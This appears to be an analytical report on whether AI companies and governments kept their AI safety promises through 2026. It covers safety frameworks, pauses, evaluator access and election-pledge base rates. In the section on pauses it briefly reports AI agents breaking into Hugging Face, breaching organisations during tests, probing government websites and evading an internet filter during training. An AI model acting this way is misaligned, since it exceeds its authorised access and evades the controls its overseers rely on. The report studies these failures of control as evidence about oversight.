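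Companies' scores on the White House commitments would have been a useful guide to which ones met the Seoul deadline. Nine of the original Seoul signatories had also signed the White House commitments. All six that scored above 60% published a framework on time, while only Cohere did so among the other three, which also included IBM and Inflection. This comparison slightly overstates how well the scores predict compliance, since the three companies that already had frameworks may have earned points for them. Still, past conduct helped distinguish the companies that met the deadline from those that didn't, which signatures could not do because all nine had signed both pledges.

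### What was in the frameworks

The success rate is lower when observers judge the content of the frameworks. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the original 16 signatories soon after the deadline. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B−, and six companies got an F. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025), from the United Nations agency for telecommunications, summarises the group's findings: six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. The share of companies that kept the promise is therefore 38% if only full compliance counts and 63% if partial compliance also counts.

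The Midas Project found that even the better frameworks had vague and incomplete thresholds. It also credited several companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with addressing biological weapons, hacking, and models that act on their own or deceive their developers. Another organisation might have distinguished full from partial compliance differently.

Some frameworks also had escape clauses. Meta promised to prevent theft of its models as far as was "commercially practicable", and Google said its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. The Seoul text has no exception for cost or for the behaviour of rivals. But it lets each company define its own thresholds, so a company could write a weak framework and follow it faithfully.

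Most companies that missed the deadline still have not published a framework. Nvidia had published one by March 2025, when METR (2025) compared twelve frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, updated that December, still counted twelve. In June 2026, almost 16 months after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute found that Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) had not published frameworks. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the largest companies that did publish had weakened key safety commitments by July 2026.

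Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed an open letter in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely. No leader of the other eight companies in the index signed it. Signing required little of him and did not bind his company, whereas a framework would have taken staff time and given outsiders something to check.

The nine companies in the index also give a rough estimate of how informative a Seoul signature was. All five with a published framework had signed, as had two of the four without one. Companies with a framework were therefore twice as likely to have signed (a likelihood ratio of two), though nine companies are too few for a reliable figure.

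### Testing before release

At the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. The British government set up an AI Safety Institute (later renamed the AI Security Institute) to do the testing.

Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of the four companies had not yet given the institute the access they had agreed to, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. When Computer Weekly asked the ministry responsible whether voluntary commitments were enough, the ministry said the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" and did not address the missing access.

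By the end of 2024, the British institute and its American counterpart had jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. Anthropic and OpenAI had also signed memoranda giving the American institute access to their models. Anyone assessing the Bletchley promise in April 2024 would have found mostly failures, but by December they would have found at least two successes. The promise had no deadline, so it is unclear whether the companies had broken it in April or were just slow.

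A company that gives access to one model is not committed to giving access to the next. The Seoul text is also weaker on access than many readers assumed. Under it, companies should assess risks before deployment and consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", including those by their home governments. An American developer's home government is the US government, so the text never clearly required American developers to let the British institute test a model before release.

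### The missing report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

All these gaps in the wording mattered in 2025, when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model yet. Google made the model available in late March without a model card, a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety tests. Fortune (2025) reported that critics thought this violated both the White House and Seoul commitments.

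Google had labelled the March release experimental. It published a model card on 16 April, about three weeks later, along with a "preview" version that was essentially the same model, according to a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI. The card did not mention outside testing. On 28 April Google added a reference to external testers but did not name them then or in its later technical reports.

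*British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reported that 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter in August, published by PauseAI, that accused Google DeepMind of violating its commitments. A company spokesperson told TIME that Google DeepMind was fulfilling its public commitments, including the Seoul ones, and that its models, Gemini 2.5 among them, went through rigorous checks, some of them by the British institute. However, the company reportedly confirmed that it had not provided access before the release.

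Whether Google broke its Seoul pledge depends on the provision. The pledge requires a risk assessment before deployment, and Google said it had tested the model internally beforehand. PauseAI argued that Google still violated the "spirit" of that requirement, because its first report came out late and did not mention external testing. The pledge also calls for public transparency but sets no deadline, so publishing a report three weeks late does not clearly breach that provision. The lawmakers' complaint about the anonymous testers is stronger, because companies had promised to explain how outsiders such as governments were involved, if at all. Google's first report did not explain this, and the revised version added very little.

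Google's earlier record would not have led an observer to expect the delay. Google had earned six of the seven points for public reporting in the White House study, whose evidence cutoff was three months before the release. But the study scored only whether a company had published certain information about its main model, not whether the information came out in time for anyone to use it in deciding whether to trust the model.

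Later evidence on outside testing is more favourable to the large developers. The Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment in 2026, partly because it worked with a range of outside testers. However, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all received a C+ in that category. This does not resolve the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro, because a company can test widely and still publish late.

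### Chinese companies

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, signed safety commitments through the AI Industry Alliance of China, an industry body with government backing. They promised, among other things, to organise staff to work on safety, test their models for serious dangers, and be open about what the models can and cannot do. These promises resemble the 2023 White House commitments and are about as hard to score. There appears to be no independent assessment of them comparable to that by Wang and colleagues.

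The available evidence about companies' conduct comes from assessments made for other purposes. In the 2026 index, Alibaba's cloud division and Z.ai each got a D− overall, and DeepSeek got an F. None of the three had published a safety framework or a detailed specification of how its models should behave. Z.ai answered the institute's questionnaire and was more open than its Chinese peers. Alibaba disclosed more than its Chinese peers about its models' tendency to act against their developers' wishes.

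These grades use a different standard from the December commitments, so they do not show that the companies broke those commitments. The evidence on the Seoul pledge is clearer, because Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI all signed it and METR lists none of them as having published a framework. Three companies are too few to establish a national pattern, and signatories from France, the United States and the United Arab Emirates also published no framework.

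The institute's reviewers thought the Chinese companies' ratings mostly reflected Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own initiative. If so, the companies' good conduct is weak evidence that they would keep a voluntary promise. If they don't publish a safety policy, that may also tell us less than it would about an American company, because a developer that has to satisfy a regulator directly has less to gain from publishing one for everyone else.

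## Did AI companies keep the safety policies they wrote themselves?

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta each promised in their safety frameworks to stop developing or hold back a model if they could not make it safe enough. By mid-2026 all four had weakened or dropped that promise, according to the Future of Life Institute. Yet Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their work later that year, sometimes when their policies did not clearly require it.

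Safety frameworks date from 2023, when METR, then called ARC Evals, was urging developers to state in advance which test results would make it too dangerous to continue without better protections. Anthropic published the first such policy that September. OpenAI followed in December, Google DeepMind in May 2024 and Meta in February 2025.

### How the promises to pause changed

| Developer | Early wording | Later wording |
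|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: pause training if the safeguards for the next capability level are not ready | February 2026: consider a delay, depending partly on its lead over competitors |
| OpenAI | 2023: release a model only if the remaining risk is "medium" or lower, and develop it further only if the risk is "high" or lower | April 2025: may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
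| Google DeepMind | 2024: put development or release on hold, or add other protocols, if safeguards are not ready | February 2025: adoption may depend on whether other developers adopt similar measures |
| Meta | February 2025: stop development if it cannot reduce a "critical" risk | By June 2026: weaker, according to one of the institute's reviewers |

Anthropic made the most prominent change, but careful readers had some warning. Its first policy already allowed looser limits in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024, sixteen months before it rewrote the promise itself, the company added a broader exception. If another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, because it would then be adding little to the total risk. If it did, it would also acknowledge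 the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME in February 2026 that it made little sense to promise to pause alone while competitors raced ahead. The company argued that if careful developers stopped and others did not, the least careful would set the pace. In the new version of its safety policy, Anthropic gave up this very demanding promise and made several smaller ones that outsiders can check more easily, including commitments to publish regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals.

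Under its 2025 clause on rivals, OpenAI would relax a requirement only after confirming that the risks had really changed, announcing the adjustment publicly, and judging that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI reasoned that a rival's release could change the danger the public already faced. Google DeepMind similarly argued that many of its protections would reduce the risk to society only if other developers adopted them too. The institute gives no reason from Meta.

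Each of these arguments is reasonable for one company, but together they make the promises fragile. If each of four developers had an independent 10% chance of releasing a dangerous model without proper safeguards in a given year, each would face a 27% chance that at least one of its three rivals would do so. That would give it grounds to relax its own policy. One of the institute's reviewers made the same complaint about all the developers, and the institute concluded that such conditions encourage a race to the bottom.

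As far as outsiders know, each company changed its wording before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its promise, so these were revisions rather than breaches. They came as competition intensified, when time inconsistency would make such changes more likely.

### The Future of Life Institute's index

The institute based its finding about the four developers on its Summer 2026 index, which covered 37 indicators in six areas. It gathered public documents and sent each company a 35-question survey. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. Its seven experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, deciding for themselves how to weight each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the six area grades to get each company's overall grade.

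| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety frameworks, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | C− |
| Z.ai | D | D− | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | D− |
| xAI | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F |

Anthropic got the best grade for its framework a few months after weakening its most important promise. The experts graded each framework on how detailed and complete it was and how firmly it bound the company. They credited Anthropic with clear definitions, a named officer responsible for the policy, and outside reviews of its risk reports.

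The headline overstates the panel's support for the finding on pauses. The institute attributes the judgments about OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to a single reviewer, and the criticism of Anthropic's retreat to "one reviewer". It keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much the panel disagreed. But anyone can compare the published policies, and the wording clearly shows the changes at Anthropic and OpenAI. The case against Google DeepMind is weaker because its original policy let it add other protocols instead of pausing.

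Critics also question who did the grading. Axios pointed out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and several panellists share its concerns. Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that publish their models' weights, since their customers can add whatever safety controls they need. This objection applies to Mistral's own grade more than to the finding about pauses, because the institute did not accuse Mistral of weakening a promise to pause. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and often cannot tell poor safety practice from poor disclosure.

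The index came out before the later pauses, but its introduction describes what the companies were saying in mid-2026. Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. All three made their support conditional on several companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. None of them offered to go first or defined what would trigger a pause.

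### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over the next four years.

OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that his team had been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests.

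The wording is still open to interpretation. "Secured to date" fixes the amount at its July 2023 level, and the four years run until July 2027. If OpenAI had 100 units of computing power when it made the promise and doubled its supply every year, it would have 800 units after three years, and the promised 20 would be only 2.5% of the total. OpenAI could also count alignment research by other teams. It might therefore meet the promise on a generous reading without providing the fifth of its total computing power that many readers thought it had promised.

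OpenAI has not published how it measured the 20%, so outsiders cannot determine whether it kept its promise. But the team that the promise was meant to support lasted less than a year. The team's early requests for computing power would have been a better guide than the announcement to how well OpenAI would fund the work.

### Bans on military use

Several companies once restricted military use of their AI. In 2018, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" applications, Meta's licence terms banned military uses of its Llama models, and Anthropic restricted government use of Claude.

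OpenAI deleted its general ban on military use in January 2024 but kept a rule against using its tools to develop weapons. It said some national security work, such as improving cybersecurity, fitted its mission. Anthropic made exceptions to its usage policy for selected government agencies that year, and in November Meta allowed American defence agencies and their contractors to use Llama. Google removed its promise not to develop AI for weapons in February 2025, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should help governments protect national security.

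The Future of Life Institute found that these companies gave up their bans in about thirteen months and that all four were seeking defence partnerships by 2026. Most announced the new rules openly, so these changes were also revisions. A usage policy is also a weaker promise than it may appear, because it mainly sets rules for customers, and the company can exempt any customer it wants.

Anthropic did keep narrower limits on the use of its models, even though it lost a Pentagon contract as a result. In February 2026 it refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. A company that did not care about those limits would probably have accepted, so the refusal is fairly strong evidence that Anthropic meant them.

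The narrower limit still permitted many military uses. Reports later linked Claude to an American strike on a school in Iran that reportedly killed around 120 children. Amodei said he did not know how the military had used Claude, but that the use did not violate Anthropic's red lines because a human had made the final decision. If so, Anthropic complied with its written limits. But someone who had relied on the earlier restrictions would have expected the company to stay much further from combat.

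### GPT-5.3-Codex and the meaning of "ambiguous"

The Midas Project's complaint against OpenAI under California's SB 53 is the clearest allegation that a leading developer broke a framework while it was in force. OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and, as a precaution, treated it as having "High" cybersecurity capability. Critics argued that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment, in case the model pursued aims its developers did not intend.

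OpenAI replied that its own wording was "ambiguous", according to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. The company said it had meant those safeguards to apply only when a model could also act autonomously over long periods, but it acknowledged having no robust way to evaluate that ability. Two critics, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, read the framework and concluded that it was not ambiguous.

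Either OpenAI broke its framework, as its critics say, or, on its own reading, the safeguards depended on a condition that the company could not reliably test. In both cases, a reader of the framework would have expected more protection than the model had. Model Republic adds that no independent body can resolve such a dispute before a release.

Google's framework raised a similar question that month, because Google had committed to new evaluations when an update brought "meaningful new capabilities". On 12 February it released an update to Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning that uses visual puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google decides what counts as a meaningful new capability. The gain looks meaningful, though solving visual puzzles is not a dangerous ability in itself.

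Promises with a date and a defined result are easier to score. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself a goal of developing an internal method for finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards. The method was meant to match all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined, and the deadline was 1 January 2027. Anthropic said it was only moderately confident of succeeding. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished on 6 October, almost three months early. The company judged the result itself, and it did not risk losing a customer or a lead over a rival by trying.

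### When companies held back

Anthropic and OpenAI have also restricted or delayed their own models several times. A forecaster would want to know whether someone who had read the companies' policies could have predicted these decisions.

| Date | What the company did | What its policy required | What else had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards | Those safeguards for a model past a danger threshold | Tests could not rule out that the model had passed it |
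| August 2026 | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run | A halt at the "Critical" level until it had defined adequate safeguards | Its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face |
| August 2026 | Anthropic suspended external cyber tests and paused riskier training for several weeks | No clear requirement | Its models had breached three organisations during tests |
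| September 2026 | OpenAI paused tool-using work on its most capable models, including training | No clear requirement | An agent had evaded an internet filter during training |
| September 2026 | OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Adequate safeguards before release, depending on the model's level | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |
| November 2026 | Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks | Only to consider a delay, under certain conditions | Anthropic said no incident had prompted the delay |

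Anthropic followed its policy most closely in 2025. It had said since 2023 that a model able to give substantial help with biological weapons would need what it called ASL-3 protections. When it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached that point, it added filters to block dangerous requests and tightened security for the model's weights. Two months later, OpenAI also applied its stricter rule while the evidence was still uncertain, treating ChatGPT agent as having "High" biological capability.

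Eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic made its ASL-3 security standard slightly easier to meet by narrowing the kinds of company insider it had to protect against. The safeguards also let Anthropic release the model on schedule, so the case tested whether it would spend money and inconvenience some users, but not whether it would pause.

OpenAI's first pause had two plausible causes. Its 2025 framework called for halting development at the "Critical" level until the company had specified adequate safeguards, and in early August OpenAI said it could not rule out that level for GPT-6 Astra. A careful reader could have forecast some interruption from this. But OpenAI had also discovered on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the Hugging Face attack, and almost any company would probably have stopped to investigate after that. OpenAI restarted its largest planned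 run on 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*, and began releasing the model six days later.

A failure of control prompted OpenAI's later pause, which had little to do with danger thresholds. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past an internet filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and then paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier failures of control, in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites. Nobody could have predicted the timing of the pause from the framework.

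The Wall Street Journal reported a few days later that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. This is stronger evidence of restraint than a pause in training, since OpenAI had already built the model and planned its release. But an insincere company might have shelved it too, because a model that ignores the limits of its task may be a bad product, and customers who remembered the summer's attacks might not have wanted it.

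A pause can be weaker evidence of sincerity when it follows an incident. Suppose that 90% of sincere developers and 75% of insincere ones would stop training for two weeks after their agents attacked another company, because continuing would invite lawsuits and new laws. The pause then has a likelihood ratio of 1.2 in favor of sincerity. If 30% of sincere developers and 5% of insincere ones would pause without an incident, the ratio is six. These figures are invented, but they show why Anthropic's November delay could be more informative than the summer pauses.

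### Anthropic's November delay

Anthropic moved the start of pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November to January. Amodei said the delay was not a response to any incident or to a credible concern that one had occurred, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The company also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects, and said it had fixed over 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that it had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

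Amodei argued that six weeks is a substantial delay because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart and Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind. By his figures, Anthropic would lose half of a three-month lead over an American rival and about an eighth to a quarter of its lead over Chinese developers. It might lose less in practice, since it can keep improving its existing models and the researchers who moved may make later training faster.

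In this case, the most recent stated intention was a better guide to the delay than the formal policy. In his essay of 12 September, Amodei called on the industry to slow down, and eleven weeks later his company did so without waiting for the others. An observer would not have expected this from the February 2026 policy or from the company's June statements, which made a pause depend on agreement among many rivals.

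Anthropic's policy also came under pressure without an incident, over its threshold for AI-assisted research. The company reaches this threshold when such research doubles the pace at which its models improve. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had made research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version in which Anthropic was less certain and wrote that it was plausible the company had exceeded a factor of two overall. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators.

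In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. A separate METR study estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That interval includes two, so the data could not show which side of the threshold the company was on.

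Five days after METR's review, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing and notes that an earlier version said the company "may imminently meet" the threshold, so Anthropic seems to have been moving toward this conclusion before METR published. Anthropic did eventually apply its own threshold, and it did so based on a forecast, which is stricter than waiting for proof. But an investor or regulator who read only the public August report would have thought the company was further from the threshold than its own staff did.

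All of these pauses lasted, or were due to last, for weeks. The companies originally promised to stop for as long as it took to make a model safe, even if a rival went ahead. No company has yet had to do that in public view, so the pauses are an encouraging sign that companies will accept short delays, but weak evidence that they would accept long ones.

### What became of the promise to embed evaluators?

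In his September essay, Amodei also promised that Anthropic would give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). Anthropic could keep this promise on its own. The team would verify that the company followed its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished products and how it trained its models. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

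Anthropic acted first. On 15 October, about a month after the essay, its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun to receive this access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees got company computers, office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may criticise in public without revealing the redacted content.

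The negotiations had been harder than the announcement suggested. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, and a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the risk report's chapter on biological and chemical weapons, needs the company's approval to publish.

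OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November, about two months after Altman's promise. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, each with a defined subject: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Transluce will look for gaps in the tests OpenAI uses to judge whether its finished models are aligned. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but it will publish some of what it learns.

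The assessors' access includes unreleased models, source code and training data, but they cannot move around the company as an employee could. Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to staff and that none can read the internal messaging system. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

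OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the programme does not meet Altman's promise. He thought the programme plausibly satisfies the White House accord, which is less demanding. OpenAI cited the accord in its announcement but did not mention what Altman had said in September.

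By early December, Anthropic had largely kept its promise, with some exclusions. OpenAI had kept part of a similar one and could still keep the rest by extending the access, since Altman set no deadline. The difference fits Belot and colleagues' finding that volunteered promises are more informative than prompted ones. Amodei volunteered his promise, while Altman was responding to a rival's while his company was under scrutiny over the Hugging Face attack. Two companies are far too few to confirm the pattern.

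Anthropic also had less left to do to meet its commitment. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and much non-public information months before the September promises. METR's large study of Anthropic's research also began before the essay, and Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the study was separate from the new commitment. Anyone who knew about this earlier work had good reason to expect Anthropic to follow through.

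Some critics think that even full compliance would achieve little. Gyges argued that METR has too few staff, that it has close social ties to the people it evaluates, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR had disclosed some of those ties. These objections are about the value of the promise, so Anthropic could keep it fully without answering them.

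## Have governments kept their own AI safety promises?

AI companies have been making safety pledges only since 2023, which is too recent to give a reliable base rate. Governments have a much longer record, because political scientists have studied for decades whether parties keep their election promises. *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Thomson, Royed and colleagues, 2017) examined more than 20,000 pledges from 57 campaigns in 12 countries. Parties that went on to govern at least partly kept a clear majority of their pledges.

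### What election pledges suggest

Thomson, Royed and colleagues (2016) give fuller figures in a manuscript of the same study, which covers 18,743 pledges from 54 campaigns. They counted a statement as a pledge only if someone could later establish whether the promised action or outcome had occurred, so "We support fair treatment for all" did not qualify. Researchers checked laws, budgets and other records. When seven of them separately scored the same 40 pledges as fully, partly or not kept, pairs agreed 93% of the time on average.

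Governing parties at least partly kept 5,044 of their 8,547 pledges, or 59%. They kept 89% of the 755 pledges to leave something as it was. Excluding those pledges, the rate is 56%, which is a better starting estimate for a promise to pass a new law.

Parties kept the largest share of their pledges when they governed alone. British parties, all governing alone with parliamentary majorities, kept 86% of their pledges at least partly. In Sweden, parties governing alone without a majority kept 87%, while a majority coalition kept 68%. American presidents' parties kept just over 60%. After controlling for other influences, Thomson and colleagues found that the odds of keeping a pledge were 66% lower in a majority coalition than under a single party with a majority. (Their text gives 76%, but the odds ratio of 0.34 in their table corresponds to 66%.) A pledge with an 80% chance of being kept under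 a single-party majority would therefore have about a 58% chance under a majority coalition.

Single-party minority governments kept their pledges no less often than single-party majority governments, so sharing the cabinet seems to have mattered more than needing opposition votes. Within coalitions, the prime minister's party had 85% higher odds of keeping a pledge than its partners, but controlling the relevant ministry made no clear difference. Each extra year in office raised the odds by 44%, and each extra percentage point of economic growth raised them by 12%. Parties that had never governed had 46% lower odds than incumbents.

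These rates are generous, because they include partly kept pledges and leave out governments that lasted less than a year. Some of the promised policies would have happened whoever won. In Germany, for example, 45% of the opposition parties' pledges came true at least partly. Voters can also punish a party for breaking an election pledge, but few of them follow what a government has told other governments about AI.

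### Britain's promised law

In its June 2024 manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful AI models. This promise is closely comparable to those in the election research because Labour won a large majority the next month and governed alone, as the British parties with the 86% record had done.

In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its legislative plans, Labour said only that it would seek to establish appropriate legislation and named no AI bill. In November, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said a law would come the following year. In June 2025, ministers postponed it again, saying they wanted a more comprehensive bill.

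Britain still had no such law in November 2026. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of legal powers to access models among ten gaps in the country's safeguards. The committee asked for an AI bill in the next parliamentary session. Until Parliament passes one, the AI Security Institute depends on companies' voluntary cooperation (Society for Computers & Law, *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*).

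By then the government had taken one step, proposing in October a new clause for a cybersecurity bill already before Parliament. Smith (2026), in the opinion piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, writes that the clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If the clause becomes law, a scorer using Thomson and colleagues' method might count Labour's pledge as partly kept. But Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported the same month that the government was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover.

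On 30 November Andy Burnham, by then the Labour prime minister, warned that AI systems might soon improve themselves without human control. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* records that he would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI and seek international agreement on four guardrails, including independent checks on developers. He wants the G20 group of large economies to sign a "Manchester compact" in November 2027, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The signing would come more than three years after the manifesto, and a compact between governments would not by itself bind any company.

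Labour has not yet kept its promise, but it has until the next general election, due by 2029, to do so. An observer can still lower their estimate that a promise will be kept, even before anyone has broken it. Suppose that British governments eventually keep 86 of 100 such pledges, that 60% of the pledges they keep have reached Parliament as a bill by this stage, and that none of the pledges they break have. A pledge without a bill would then have about a 71% chance of being kept, or about 55% if 80% of the kept pledges had reached Parliament by now. The 60% and 80% are invented, and the 86% comes from governments elected between 1974 and 1992.

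### The American executive order

President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, required any company training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations to tell the federal government about the training, how it protected the model's weights, and the results of its safety tests. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence.

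The Biden administration said in January 2024 that it had started to require reports from developers, and in September the Commerce Department proposed a regulation to make the reports regular. The department had not finished the regulation when Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than 15 months after Biden signed it. The voluntary accord of September 2026 did not restore the requirement to report.

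When Trump revoked the order, he kept a pledge in the July 2024 Republican platform. Better evidence of Biden's sincerity would not have helped forecast the revocation. If an observer just before the election had given Trump a 50% chance of winning and a 90% chance of keeping the pledge if he won, the chance of revocation would have been 45%. Presidents' parties usually keep much less than 90% of their pledges, but many pledges need Congress, and this one needed only Trump's signature.

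### From Bletchley to Paris

Two days after Biden signed his order, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States, Britain and China, issued the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI summit. They warned that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, and resolved to study the risks together and meet again.

Few of these intentions would count as pledges under Thomson and colleagues' test, but the promise to meet again would, and the governments kept it by meeting in Seoul in May 2024 and Paris in February 2025. Britain and the United States also set up the safety institutes they had announced around the time of the first summit. Both still exist under new names. The American institute receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget, according to the Associated Press. Setting up an institute required money but no new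 law, and companies had little reason to oppose it.

In Paris, about 60 countries signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain refused. The American vice president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation in his speech there. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security.

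The United States and Britain did not break the Bletchley Declaration by refusing to sign a later statement, because the declaration did not oblige anyone to sign one. The American refusal was still informative, because it came three weeks after Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI and matched what Vance said. Britain's refusal is harder to interpret, because it may have wanted a stronger text or may have wanted to stay close to Washington.

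### Europe's postponed rules

The EU had gone beyond promises by passing a law, the AI Act. The Act sets separate duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers. These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

In July 2025, after dozens of European companies had asked for a delay to the EU's AI Act, a European Commission spokesman said there would be no pause. That November, the Commission proposed delaying some of the Act's duties. The European Parliament and the member states agreed, and according to the National Law Review the delay took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of those duties would have begun. The new start dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

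This was a revision rather than a breach, and it may be only a delay of 12 to 16 months. But a company that had spent money to be ready on time gained no advantage over one that had waited. The organisations writing the EU's technical standards had missed their 2025 deadline, which left companies without an agreed way to show that they complied. That missed deadline was a better warning of the change than the spokesman's statement.

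### American and Chinese statements

On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. There is no public evidence that either country has acted otherwise, but outsiders cannot inspect either country's nuclear launch systems. The United States had already adopted this policy in 2022, so its promise was not new. In Downs and colleagues' terms, the statement has little depth, and compliance with it is weak evidence that either country would accept a limit it disliked.

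The statement also covers only nuclear weapons. The unwritten understanding that Bessent described in November 2026 would extend human control to other military decisions. Xi said at the Shenzhen summit that month that the two countries should ensure AI "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). That goal is broader still, and no one could measure compliance with it.

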